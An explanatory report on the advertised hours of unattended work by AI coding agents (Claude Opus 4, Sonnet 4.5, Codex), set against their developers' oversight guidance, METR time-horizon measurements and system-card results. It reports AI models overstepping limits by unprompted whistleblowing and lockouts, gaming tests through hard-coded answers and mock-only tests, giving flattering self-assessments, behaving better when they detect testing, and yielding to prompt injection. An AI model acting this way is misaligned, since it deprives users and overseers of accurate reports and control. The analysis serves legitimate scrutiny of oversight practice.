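# AI coding agents: advertised hours of unattended operation and their developers' guidance on human oversight

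## What an unattended run is and how people supervise one

A coding agent is a language model that uses tools to write, run and test code in a loop until it judges a task finished. Programmers use these agents to fix bugs, add features and rewrite old software, usually through a product that connects the model to their files and command line. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two of the best-known products. An agent may work for a few seconds or many hours after a single instruction. An unattended run is a stretch of that work during which no person approves, answers or corrects anything.

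In 2025 the length of such runs became a selling point. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on May 22, citing a customer's report of a seven-hour run, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on September 29, citing more than thirty hours. OpenAI released GPT-5-Codex on September 15, citing more than seven hours, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on November 19, citing more than a day. Google released two coding agents that year, Jules and Antigravity, and advertised that both could work in the background, but it does not appear to have advertised a run length in hours for either.

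Anthropic and OpenAI also told customers to review the agents' work, restrict their permissions, or be careful with instructions that encourage the agents to take initiative. This advice conflicts with the advertised hours only if it calls for the kind of supervision that was missing during the run.

### How a coding agent works

Suppose a programmer types, "The checkout page adds sales tax twice. Fix it." The product sends the model this instruction and a list of the tools it may use. The model answers with a tool call, which is a request to run a command or edit a file. The program around the model, which engineers call the harness, carries out the request and adds the result to the session's history. The model reads the updated history and produces its next call. It might search for the tax function, open the file, change a line and run the tests. If a test fails, the error message goes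 into the history, and the model tries something else. The loop ends when the model replies without a tool call.

Anthropic documents this cycle for the toolkit underneath Claude Code. Codex has the same structure, according to InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026), which summarizes *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, a post by OpenAI engineer Bolin (2026). A turn is the time from the instruction until the agent stops.

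No step in the loop requires a person, and the loop has no set time limit. According to Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, Claude stops when it judges that it has completed the task or needs additional context. Developers can add external limits, such as a cap on cost. Without them, a turn lasts as long as the model keeps finding another step to take.

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and every file it opens or test result it receives uses up some of that space. When the window fills, the harness can shorten the session's history so that the agent can continue. Runs of many hours generally depend on this step, called compaction. The shortened history may lack details from early in the session, including something the programmer asked for at the start.

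Much of what developers publish about a model's limits appears in its system card, the report on safety tests that accompanies a release. Outside evaluators sometimes contribute. The nonprofit METR (2026), for example, had ten business days of access to Claude Opus 5.5 for testing and wrote a summary for Anthropic's card. Anthropic could review and edit the draft before METR signed off on the final text. The summary covered whether the model speeds up AI research. METR said it did not assess whether the model had particular alignment properties, that is, whether its behavior fits what people intend.

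How readily a model stops to ask depends partly on post-training, which shapes how the model behaves after it has learned to predict text. One method is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, receives scores and shifts towards whatever scored well. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains that this method has driven gains in coding and mathematics because a computer can check the answers. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, concludes from OpenAI's data that the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. Both Codex launches fall within that period.

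### Running time, task difficulty and correct work

A run's elapsed time is roughly the number of steps multiplied by the average time per step. Slow hardware or an hour-long test suite makes steps longer, and finding and fixing mistakes adds steps, so a run can take more time without the agent getting more done.

In a hypothetical example, two agents are each asked to move a payroll program with twenty functions to a new database, which would take a skilled person about eight hours. Agent A needs 180 steps of 30 seconds each. Agent B takes 90 seconds per step and needs 360 steps because it keeps breaking things and repairing them.

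| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Time a skilled person would need | 8 hours | 8 hours |
| Elapsed running time | 1.5 hours | 9 hours |
| Functions that work afterwards | 20 of 20 | 12 of 20 |

Agent B's developer could truthfully advertise nine hours of autonomous work. On hardware three times as fast, the figure would drop to three hours, with the same twelve functions working. A long run shows that an agent can keep going without crashing or losing track of its task, but it is weak evidence of ability unless one also knows what the agent produced. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI*, an article about AI that speeds up its own development, uses the thirty-hour figure for Claude to illustrate two years of progress. The software that Claude built in that time is better evidence of that progress than the number of hours.

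The second row of numbers that people quote in hours comes from METR, and it measures the difficulty of tasks. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt a large set of software tasks and records how long they take. Models then attempt the same tasks, with six independent runs at each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the human task length at which a model should succeed half the time. To find it, METR fits a logistic curve, which one can write as

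P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. At t = h the formula gives one half. Asking for more reliability shortens the horizon: if β is 1, the model reaches 80% success only on tasks a quarter as long as h.

In a January 2026 note on the limitations of its time horizon measure, METR (2026) describes the horizon as an amount of serial human labor that the AI can replace, and says it is not how long an agent can act autonomously. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a model with a two-hour horizon may need well under an hour for a task that takes a person two hours. It may also run for much longer than two hours if the task is harder or if it handles the task badly. METR estimated the horizon of GPT-5, the model on which OpenAI built GPT-5-Codex,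 at around 2 hours and 17 minutes. This does not contradict OpenAI's claim of more than seven hours of work, because OpenAI's figure is the time the agent spent working, while METR's is the time a person would need for the task.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the time horizon measure, found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's at around 50 minutes. In April 2026 METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released that February, was 12 hours. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model could solve some of the hardest tasks METR had. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the version of the suite that METR (2026) introduced that January would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five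 of those.

When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some tasks in June, and its time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, about 71 hours if it excluded those runs, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR considered none of the three estimates robust. In November, METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which adds far longer and more open-ended tasks. Models did worse where the work required judgment. Newsroom America reports that METR staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

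The trend seems more reliable than any single estimate of a time horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A tenfold increase in the horizon may also be harder at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are of nearly the same difficulty for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

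In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus makes the more basic objection that a graph requiring only half the attempts to succeed does not address reliability at all. METR replies that measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, and that a few broken ones could distort the result. It expects the trend at higher reliability to look similar, since the 50% and 80% trends do. That may be right, but the length of the horizon matters more than its trend to someone deciding whether to leave an agent alone. Claude Mythos Preview's horizon was about sixteen hours at 50% success and about four at 80%.

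Neither running time nor task difficulty measures how much correct work an agent produces in an actual workplace. Some of the best data on this comes from OpenAI researchers' own use of coding agents, published in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Between March and October, the estimated share of tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for work that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for work of four to eight hours. The success rate depended heavily on the type of work, at 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

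In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates from this data that OpenAI's agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes. The exact number depends on Naam's adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, but the gap between benchmark and workplace results is large enough that it would remain even if the estimate were well off. METR's tasks come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, both of which much real work lacks.

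### Four kinds of supervision

People can supervise an agent before an action, during the run or after it. With an approval prompt, the product pauses before an action, such as running a command that changes the database, and asks for permission. Many products also offer an auto-approve setting, which lets the agent act without asking. Human interruption happens when someone watching the agent sees it going wrong and stops or redirects it. A run that nobody is watching is unattended, even if the product has a stop button.

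The model can also stop on its own, which is a check-in. In the sales tax example, it might ask whether past customers should get refunds. The product does not force this pause, so it depends on the model's training and on what the programmer said at the start. An instruction to finish without asking questions makes it less likely. In post-run review, a person inspects the finished work before it joins the main code or reaches customers. Anthropic describes the loop as ending when Claude "hands back something it believes works", and the person is then responsible for checking it.

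Even if a run has no approval prompts, interruptions or check-ins, a person can still supervise its result by reviewing it carefully afterward. For example, someone might start an agent in the evening with auto-approve on and read every changed line the next morning. Conversely, a programmer might approve forty commands in an afternoon and then merge the code without reading it.

A turn can last longer than any unattended run within it, because the agent may have to stop for permission. If an agent works for three hours on one instruction but needs permission at the end of each of the first two hours, the turn lasts three hours and the longest unattended run lasts one. A developer who advertises "three hours" without mentioning the approvals omits information that customers need before leaving the agent unattended.

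People can therefore follow advice to review code before merging it and still leave an agent unattended for any length of time, but following advice to approve each command would break up the run. If restricted permissions mean that the agent must ask before each risky action, someone has to be available to answer. Nobody needs to be present to enforce the restrictions if the agent instead works in a sealed-off copy of the project with no access to the internet or customer data, although it cannot do some tasks there. Advice to be careful with instructions that invite initiative applies before the run starts and does not directly shorten it, but it does concern how much an agent should decide while alone.

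Oversight advice that is compatible with unattended runs may still be inadequate. A reviewer can reject bad code the next morning, but cannot take back an email the agent sent overnight or, without a backup, restore a database it deleted. Safeguards against such actions have to be in place before the agent takes them, through an approval prompt, a check-in or a limit on what the agent can access.

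## Claude Opus 4: the seven-hour run at Rakuten, May 2025

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, on May 22, 2025, and made Claude Code generally available the same day. On the launch page, *Introducing Claude 4*, Anthropic wrote that Rakuten, a Japanese e-commerce company, had tested Opus 4 with "a demanding open-source refactor running independently for 7 hours with sustained performance". To refactor code is to reorganize it without changing what it does. In its own description of the model, Anthropic said only that it could work continuously for "several hours" on tasks that take thousands of steps.

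Reporters also got the story from Anthropic. Fortune (2025) quoted a Rakuten manager as saying that Opus 4 "coded autonomously for nearly seven hours" and described this as an example Anthropic had provided. VentureBeat (2025) went further, presenting the run as a sign of what AI could accomplish "without human intervention".

Dastin (2025) reported in Reuters's launch coverage, *Startup Anthropic says its new AI model can code for hours*, that an Anthropic researcher had set up Opus 4 to play the video game Pokémon for 24 hours, compared with about 45 minutes for the previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The nearest comparison for coding is a spoken estimate by Alex Albert, Anthropic's head of developer relations, in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic launches new frontier models* (2025). He said that users could get "maybe 30 minutes to an hour" of coherent work from earlier models. Albert attributed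 much of the improvement to training in the use of memory, in which Opus 4 writes notes to a file and consults them after its context has been cleared.

### What Rakuten's engineer did

The fullest account of the run is a customer story, Anthropic's *Rakuten accelerates development with Claude Code*, which Rakuten also published in nearly identical form. Kenta Naruse, a machine learning engineer at Rakuten, asked Claude Code to implement a specific method of extracting activation vectors in vLLM, an open-source library for running language models. Activation vectors are lists of numbers that a model computes internally as it processes text. Anthropic says the library has 12.5 million lines of code in several programming languages. Claude Code finished in a single seven-hour run, and its results matched those of a reference method with 99.9% numerical accuracy. The story does not name the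 model, but the customer, the length of the run and the open-source project all match the launch claim.

The job sounds more like adding a feature than refactoring. It also had a known right answer to check the output against, which much programming work lacks. Anthropic lists "99.9% accuracy on complex code modifications" among the story's key results, which is broader than the evidence supports. Agreement with a reference method is good evidence that the new code calculates the right numbers, but it doesn't show whether the change was readable, whether it broke anything else in vLLM, or whether the library's maintainers would have accepted it.

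Naruse wrote no code during the run but reported giving Claude "occasional guidance", and described the human input as minimal. Each intervention ended a stretch of unattended work, so the longest stretch was probably shorter than seven hours. If Naruse stepped in n times, at least one stretch lasted 7/(n + 1) hours or more. With two interventions, for example, the longest would have been at least 2 hours and 20 minutes. It could have been close to seven hours if all the guidance came near the start. "Independently" is accurate in the sense that Claude wrote all the code.

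In the story, Anthropic and Rakuten do not say how many interventions there were or describe the guidance. They also do not say whether Naruse approved commands along the way or had turned the approval prompts off, how long the job would have taken a person, who reviewed the code afterwards, or how many attempts Naruse made. "A single run" means that he did not stitch several sessions together, but earlier runs may have failed. A success on the only attempt would be much stronger evidence than the best result from ten attempts.

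Rakuten's later comments suggest that the run was unusually good. In 2026 Anthropic published *Working at the frontier*, an interview with Yusuke Kaji, the Rakuten manager whose statement had accompanied the 2025 launch. Anthropic wrote that before its newer model Claude Fable 5, giving an agent a multi-hour task without human oversight "was always a gamble". Kaji said that an agent that started in the wrong direction could spend much of the run recovering, or never finish, and that the team had needed to break work into well-defined chunks. Anthropic was promoting the newer model and had a reason to make the older ones look worse, but Kaji spoke for the same customer and was describing the period that includes the seven-hour run. By September 2025 the seven-hour figure had already become a benchmark for the model, and Axios' *Anthropic's latest Claude model can work for 30 hours on its own*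 (2025) presented the next claim as a big step up from it.

### The warning about initiative

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), the safety report published with the two models, found that Opus 4 was more willing than earlier models to take initiative when it had tools to act with. The extreme cases came from simulations in which the users were doing something seriously wrong, the model had access to a command line, and its system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer gives a model) included a phrase such as "take initiative" or "act boldly". In these simulations, Opus 4 frequently took drastic steps, such as locking users out of systems or sending bulk emails to journalists and law enforcement.

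In one simulation, Opus 4 was an assistant at a drug company and found evidence of a plan to falsify clinical trial data. The user had asked only a simple, loosely related question, but the model emailed a detailed report to the US Food and Drug Administration and copied in a news organization before the user could intervene. Anthropic saw similar but milder actions with subtler system prompts. It advised users to "exercise caution" with instructions that invite such behavior "in contexts that could appear ethically questionable".

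This advice concerns particular prompts in particular settings. The programmer Willison (2025), in *System Card*, quoted a summary from the original card in which Anthropic said that the extremes appeared "in narrow contexts". Nothing in Rakuten's account suggests that Naruse's job was one of them, since extracting activation vectors from an open-source library raises no obvious ethical question. Anthropic did not tell users in that warning to review code or stay at the keyboard, so a customer could follow it fully and still leave an agent alone for seven hours.

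Anthropic also compared how often different models took surprising, high-impact actions without being directly asked. Claude-based auditors played the user in simulated conversations, and Anthropic ran a classifier over 414 transcripts. The classifier found 58 cases for Opus 4, 45 for Claude Sonnet 3.7, 42 for Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 36 for Sonnet 4. Because the auditors were looking for problems, these counts don't show how often a programmer would encounter such actions. The increase from Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4 is modest, although Anthropic noted that Opus 4's actions were often more extreme. Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025), which covers the follow-up model, Claude Opus 4.1, says that the company had not been aiming for whistleblowing in training and was not comfortable trusting the model's judgment there.

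One finding in the same part of the card does apply to ordinary programming. When asked for one specific change, Opus 4 tended to do a broad cleanup of the surrounding code. The advice about initiative does not cover these unrequested edits, which could add considerably to what a reviewer has to read over a seven-hour job.

### Shortcuts on coding tasks

On the launch page, Anthropic reported that both new models were 65% less likely than Sonnet 3.7 to use "shortcuts or loopholes" on tasks especially susceptible to them. The technical term is reward hacking, which means meeting the formal requirements of a task while defeating its purpose. An agent might, for example, write code that returns the exact number a test expects instead of calculating it. The system card gives average reductions of 67% for Opus 4 and 69% for Sonnet 4, and Albert told SiliconANGLE that the reduction was about 80%.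 All of these figures are relative to a model that cheated often, so the rates themselves are more useful. These are the rates in the corrected card:

| Test | Sonnet 3.7 | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks prone to shortcuts, judged by a classifier | 44% | 9% | 4% |
| The same tasks, judged by hidden tests | 23% | 13% | 12% |
| Impossible tasks, plain request | 78% | 51% | 51% |
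| Impossible tasks, with instructions not to cheat | 80% | 19% | 7% |
| First training environment | 54% | 15% | 13% |
| Second training environment | 4% | 2% | 2% |

Of these tests, the impossible tasks most resemble an unattended run. Anthropic gave Claude Code realistic requests that had no legitimate solution, because of a faulty test or a missing dependency, and approved every action automatically. The model kept going until it admitted it could not complete the task or cheated. Given a plain request, Opus 4 cheated about half the time.

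In one example, Opus 4 had to write a function that calculates integrals. One of the four tests expected 0.152621 where the correct answer was about 0.8427. Opus 4 wrote a correct function, saw the test fail, and added a special case that produced the wrong number. It mentioned the special case in its closing message, so a careful reviewer could have caught it. Anthropic then repeated the task with a longer request, telling the model not to hard-code answers and to report any incorrect tests. This time Opus 4 kept the correct function and reported the error.

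Few real projects are impossible as a whole, so 51% is not an estimate of how often a seven-hour run goes wrong. But a long job may well include a step the agent cannot complete honestly, and if nobody is there, the agent must either report the problem or hide it. The extra instructions are therefore the part of the card most relevant to a run like Rakuten's. They take a minute to add and do not require anyone to be present.

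The extra instructions also helped Opus 4 less than Anthropic first reported. The original card gave Opus 4's cheating rate with those instructions as 5%. In the addendum, on August 5, Anthropic corrected this to 19% and changed Sonnet 4's rate from 10% to 7%. It corrected the main card on September 2 but left the caption under the table unchanged. The caption still lists the reduction in cheating as more than ninefold for Opus 4 and 4.5-fold for Sonnet 4, but the corrected rates give factors of about 2.7 and 7.3. It also suggests that Opus 4 may be easier to steer away from cheating than Sonnet 4, while the corrected rates suggest the opposite.

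The 67% average for Opus 4 also appears to be out of date. A simple average of the six rates in the table is 61% lower for Opus 4 than for Sonnet 3.7, or 66% lower using the old 5% figure. The same calculation for Sonnet 4 gives a 69% reduction, which matches the card. Anthropic does not explain on the launch page how it arrived at 65%, so it is hard to tell whether the error affected that number.

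### What Claude Code's documentation allowed

Anthropic's advice on supervising everyday coding was in its product documentation. Its spring 2025 guide to good practice, *Claude Code*, explains that the product asked for permission by default before any action that might modify the user's system. Users could exempt particular tools and commands, or start the program with an option named "dangerously skip permissions", which let Claude "work uninterrupted until completion". Anthropic recommended this option for work like fixing lint errors (small faults found by a checking program) and generating boilerplate code. It warned that the option could lead to lost data, a damaged system or stolen information, and told users to run it in a container (a sealed-off environment) without internet access.

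Anthropic's launch-week documentation allowed for unattended use. *Manage permissions and security* (2025), in a copy dated May 25, offers a ready-made container in which users can skip the permission prompts "for unattended operation". A firewall blocks all but a short list of approved sites. Anthropic's *Development containers* warns that a malicious project could still steal anything inside the container, including the user's Claude Code credentials, and recommends using it only with trusted code. Both pages also tell users to monitor Claude's activities but don't explain how to do that during unattended operation, though reading the logs afterward might count. Anthropic's 2026 documentation still insists on isolation, telling users always to run such sessions inside a container, a virtual machine or Anthropic's own sandbox.

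Even with approval prompts on, supervision could decrease during a long session. Under the May 2025 rules, a user who answered "don't ask again" for a shell command approved it permanently in that project, and the same answer for file edits lasted until the session ended. In a seven-hour job that runs the same tests repeatedly, most of the prompts might come in the first hour.

Anthropic's guidance thus permitted a seven-hour unattended run if the agent worked in isolation. But Naruse's task was a substantial change to a very large library, unlike lint fixes and boilerplate, which are easy to check. For work like that, Anthropic's good-practice guide recommended staying involved, saying that users would "typically get better results by being an active collaborator". It suggested approving a plan before any coding began, interrupting Claude when it went off course, and having a second Claude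 session review the first one's code.

The launch page gives none of this advice beside the seven-hour claim. The closest it comes is a note that Claude Code's new editor extensions make proposed edits easier to review. Naruse's occasional guidance was fairly close to what the documentation recommended, but a customer who read only that the refactor ran "independently" would not have known that an engineer was guiding it.

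## Claude Sonnet 4.5: more than thirty hours, September 2025

Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 four months after citing a seven-hour run for Claude Opus 4. On the launch page, *Introducing Claude Sonnet 4.5*, the company wrote that it had observed the model "maintaining focus for more than 30 hours on complex, multi-step tasks". It did not say what the tasks were, whether they involved programming, or whether anyone was supervising. Reporters published several more specific versions of the claim the same day, but these were inconsistent with each other.

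### Where the thirty hours came from

The launch page also includes a testimonial in which the chief executive of iGent AI, a software startup, credits Sonnet 4.5 with "30+ hours of autonomous coding". This goes further than Anthropic's own sentence because it specifies coding and implies that nobody was helping. The testimonial does not mention a project, result or number of runs. Crouse (2025) quoted it under the headline *Anthropic’s Claude Sonnet 4.5 Can Code Autonomously for 30+ Hours*, which presents the customer's praise as an established ability.

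The best-known version involves a chat application, which Anthropic described to the press but not on the launch page. Field (2025), in *Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 4.5 in latest bid for AI agents*, an article for The Verge, reported that the model ran by itself for 30 hours to build an app similar to Slack or Teams. It wrote about 11,000 lines of code, a figure Field attributes to Anthropic, and stopped only when it had completed the task. Nolan (2025), in *Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model it says can build software*, probably describes the same run for Fortune, but with "minimal oversight", which is a weaker claim than running by itself. As with Rakuten's run, "minimal" oversight could include guidance that would make the longest unattended stretch much shorter than the total.

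David Hershey, an Anthropic researcher, gave TechCrunch a different account. According to its report, republished as Business Ghana's *Anthropic launches Claude Sonnet 4.5*, Hershey had seen the model code autonomously for "up to 30 hours" during early trials with enterprise customers. In that time it built an application, set up databases, bought domain names and performed a SOC 2 audit. In a real SOC 2 audit, an independent accounting firm examines a company's security controls, so the model presumably checked its own work against the same criteria. Neowin's *Anthropic launches Claude Sonnet 4.5, claims it's the world's best coding model* places the run in Anthropic's internal testing instead. There may have been several runs of about thirty hours, or reporters may have received different descriptions of one.

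Anthropic also had Sonnet 4.5 rebuild the Claude.ai web app, reportedly in five and a half hours with about 3,000 tool calls. BGR's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 Launches With A Surprise Experiment* says that no other Claude model produced a working version. That comparison is more informative than the running time because the models attempted the same job. TBPN's *Alex Albert on Claude Sonnet 4.5 launch* (2025), a summary of an interview with Anthropic's head of developer relations, gives 20 to 30 hours for a rebuild of the company's front end. Albert may have been describing a different attempt, or the summary may have confused the web app with the chat app.

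Anthropic does not appear to have published the chat app's source code, the instructions the model received or a log of the session. After Slashdot's *New Claude Model Runs 30-Hour Marathon To Create 11,000-Line Slack Clone* repeated The Verge's figures, a reader asked where the code was. The thirty-hour claim was much bolder than the claim about the Rakuten run but came with less evidence. The Rakuten run had a named engineer, a named library and a numerical check of the result.

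### Thirty hours of effort

A commenter in *tdko's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, objected that anyone could get an older model to work continuously for thirty hours by slowing it down. The figures for the chat app leave room for this doubt. Eleven thousand lines in thirty hours is about six lines a minute, and a model like Sonnet 4.5 could write all eleven thousand in about an hour. The rest of the time must have gone on planning, testing, waiting and rewriting. Without a log, outsiders can't tell how much of that time the agent spent making progress and how much it spent repairing its own mistakes.

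The same METR thread lists 50% time horizons of 113 minutes for Sonnet 4.5, 80 for Opus 4 and 68 for Sonnet 4. These horizons are measured by how long a task would take a person. From Opus 4 to Sonnet 4.5, the advertised running time more than quadrupled, while the time horizon grew by about 40%. GPT-5 had a longer horizon than Sonnet 4.5, at 137 minutes, but two weeks before Sonnet 4.5's release OpenAI had advertised only about seven hours for the coding model based on GPT-5. A customer who compared the two companies' models by advertised hours would probably have misjudged which was more capable.

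METR puts the historical error bars on these estimates at about a factor of two in each direction, although comparisons between models are somewhat more precise. The horizon also depends heavily on the type of work. METR gives Sonnet 4.5 a horizon of only about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

Still, the model made three thousand tool calls in five and a half hours during the web app rebuild, or one every 6.6 seconds, so nobody was slowing it down. A horizon of 113 minutes also does not rule out success on a much longer task. If β is 1 in METR's formula, the model would have about a 6% chance of completing a task that takes a person thirty hours. With ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one success would be nearly half.

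The harness and the choice of task could also have improved the odds. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* notes that METR tests most models in its own standard harness, and a harness designed for long projects might do better. The internet has plenty of example code for chat apps, so building one from scratch is probably easier for a model than an equally long job in a company's unfamiliar software.

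The run may therefore have gone as Anthropic described, but Anthropic did not say how often such runs succeed, which customers need to know when deciding whether to leave an agent alone for thirty hours.

### The harness behind a long run

Anthropic's later work suggests that Sonnet 4.5 needed considerable help to keep going. In a 2026 post on building applications without human intervention, Anthropic engineer Prithvi Rajasekaran reported that the model showed "context anxiety", wrapping up work early when it judged that its context window was nearly full. Compaction alone did not fix this. The harness had to clear the context entirely and start a fresh agent with a written handoff covering the work so far and the next steps. Claude Opus 4.5, released two months after Sonnet 4.5, largely stopped showing this behavior.

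Anthropic did not explain on the launch page how the harness for the thirty-hour runs worked, though it did announce two features, context editing and a memory tool, that let agents "run even longer". Prabaker and Wilson (2026) observe in *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)* that demonstrations of hours-long runs usually do not show the harness. A customer who switched to Sonnet 4.5 in an existing product would not necessarily get runs of the same length. One launch customer, Cognition, rebuilt its coding agent, Devin, around the model and reported that the new version was twice as fast and scored 12% better on its tests for junior developers' work. The launch page attributes a 12% improvement in Devin's scores to Sonnet 4.5 without mentioning the rebuild.

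Rajasekaran's post also gives a reason to be cautious about The Verge's statement that the model stopped only when it had completed the task. The model itself judged that the task was complete, and Rajasekaran found that agents confidently praised their work even when it was obviously mediocre. Applications from Anthropic's earlier harnesses, one of which used Sonnet 4.5, often looked impressive but had real bugs. When Rajasekaran asked the stronger Opus 4.5 to build a video game maker on its own, the editing screens appeared, but the game's characters did not respond to the controls.

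A separate agent, which clicked through the application and graded it, eventually did better. In early trials it found real problems but then rationalized approving the work anyway. After several rounds of adjustment it caught many bugs, but it still missed some in parts of the application it had not explored. For someone who finds 11,000 new lines of code in the morning, the agent's own report of success is not a substitute for a review, even though reading the code properly would take many hours.

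### What the launch page told developers

Anthropic announced several tools that make long runs easier to control. The most useful for an individual programmer is probably checkpoints, a new Claude Code feature that saves the state of the work and lets the user return to it instantly. If an agent makes a mistake in hour four and the user notices in hour nine, the user can go back to hour four instead of sorting through five hours of edits.

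Checkpoints help only after someone notices a problem, and they can't reverse what the agent has done outside the project. Hershey's example included buying domain names, and restoring earlier files would not refund the purchase.

The other control was for developers building their own agents. Anthropic released the infrastructure behind Claude Code as the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit that includes permission systems meant to "balance autonomy with user control". The launch page has no guidance on where to set that balance, which actions should require approval, or whether a thirty-hour job needs different settings from a ten-minute one.

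The only passage about human review is a testimonial in which a finance customer praises the model for "investment-grade insights that require less human review". The customer does not say how much review remained or how anyone established that the rest was unnecessary, though better analysis may need fewer corrections. Speaking to Axios, Anthropic's product lead Scott White similarly described Claude's progress from an assistant to a collaborator to "a full, autonomous agent".

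Anthropic does not tell developers to review the code anywhere on the page. It recommends upgrading to Sonnet 4.5 "for all uses" and refers readers to the system card and documentation for details. A launch announcement does not have to include full instructions, and Anthropic had published advice on permissions and isolation elsewhere. But it chose to include a customer's remark about needing less review, and could easily have added a sentence advising people to check the results of long runs.

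### Attacks and shortcuts in the system card

In the system card for Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic reported that the model was substantially safer than its predecessors. It complied with only 2 of 150 prohibited requests for malicious code, a safety score of 98.7%, compared with 89.3% for Sonnet 4. But it did worse than Sonnet 4 when the malware was hidden in files and the request looked innocent, refusing 52% of those requests compared with 77%. With the extra instructions and reminders that Claude Code supplies in normal use, both models refused about 95% or more.

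Prompt injection is a greater concern when an agent works unattended, because nobody is watching for odd behavior. An attacker hides instructions in a file, email or web page in the hope that the agent will obey them, and longer sessions generally expose the agent to more outside text. Across 500 test cases with command-line tools, Sonnet 4.5 resisted 96.0% of attacks by itself and 99.4% with Anthropic's additional safeguards. When the model operated a computer through the screen, it resisted 78.0% by itself and 82.6% with safeguards, so more than one attack in six succeeded even with the safeguards. These tests do not measure how often attacks occur in ordinary coding sessions, most of which probably encounter none.

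Anthropic also repeated its reward-hacking tests. It had made them harsher since May, so the rates are not comparable with those in the Claude 4 card.

| Test | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks prone to shortcuts, judged by a classifier | 1% | 14% | 16% | 14% |
| Coding tasks prone to shortcuts, judged by hidden tests | 1% | 7% | 6% | 5% |
| Impossible tasks, plain request | 53% | 80% | 85% | 70% |
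| Impossible tasks, with instructions not to cheat | 20% | 45% | 30% | 28% |
| Training environment | 2% | 10% | 15% | 13% |

Sonnet 4.5 improved greatly on solvable tasks but less on impossible ones. Anthropic overstates the second improvement in a caption that calls the model half as likely to cheat without special instructions. The model's 53% rate is about a quarter lower than Sonnet 4's and a third lower than Opus 4.1's. Even when told not to cheat, Sonnet 4.5 cheated on one task in five. Rates in real use should be much lower, because Anthropic designed these tasks to provoke cheating and ran them outside Claude Code, where models tend to cheat less.

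The remaining shortcuts were also harder to spot. Sonnet 4.5 sometimes wrote tests that checked a mock, which is a simplified stand-in for part of a program, instead of the real code. A reviewer who saw only that every test had passed would miss this. Anthropic also noticed that the model could be overconfident and not critical enough of its own code, but the company had no evaluation that reliably measured how often this happened. Simple prompting usually got the model to find and correct its mistakes, but in a thirty-hour unattended run the harness would have to supply the prompts.

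### Tests that the model recognized

For its main alignment assessment, Anthropic had other Claude models play out hundreds of scenarios with Sonnet 4.5 and grade its behavior. Sonnet 4.5's overall score for misaligned behavior, which covers helping with misuse and taking harmful actions unprompted, was less than half of Sonnet 4's. It took deceptive actions twice in a separate set of about 52,000 prompts that gave it opportunities for blackmail, sabotage and similar acts.

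Sonnet 4.5 often recognized that it was being tested, and it behaved unusually well when it did. Anthropic found remarks or refusals showing this awareness in about 13% of the transcripts from its automated audits. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found them 16.6% of the time, compared with 3.5% for Sonnet 4 and 1.6% for Opus 4.1. Apollo Research, a nonprofit that studies deception in AI, reported unambiguous references to testing at a rate of 58%, up from 22% for Opus 4.1. Each group used its own scenarios, so the three rates are not comparable. Apollo could not rule out that the model deceived less partly because it knew it was being tested.

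To address this concern, Anthropic filtered out obviously unrealistic messages, which reduced the model's awareness of being tested by about 25% and increased misaligned behavior by only about 5%. Researchers also tried to suppress the patterns inside the model that represent the suspicion of being tested. Even the highest rates of misbehavior they then saw were lower than those of earlier models. The improvement was therefore probably real, although its size is uncertain.

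In one published transcript, the scenario placed Sonnet 4.5 in an automated research system with permission to change configuration files and no human oversight. The model took the lack of oversight as a sign of a test or a trick, and answered that it should not modify systems without clear human approval. Anthropic called some of its reasons strange, because working autonomously and editing configuration files are fairly common in real use. If the model was cautious because the setup seemed suspicious, it may be less cautious in a customer's overnight job that looks normal.

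Anthropic does not describe any of the agentic safety or reward-hacking tests as lasting close to thirty hours. In the automated audits, the median investigation involved at least 60 messages to the model. The web app rebuild reportedly took about 3,000 tool calls, though a tool call is not the same as a message. The UK institute received an early version of the model on September 22, a week before the launch, so it had little time for many very long runs.

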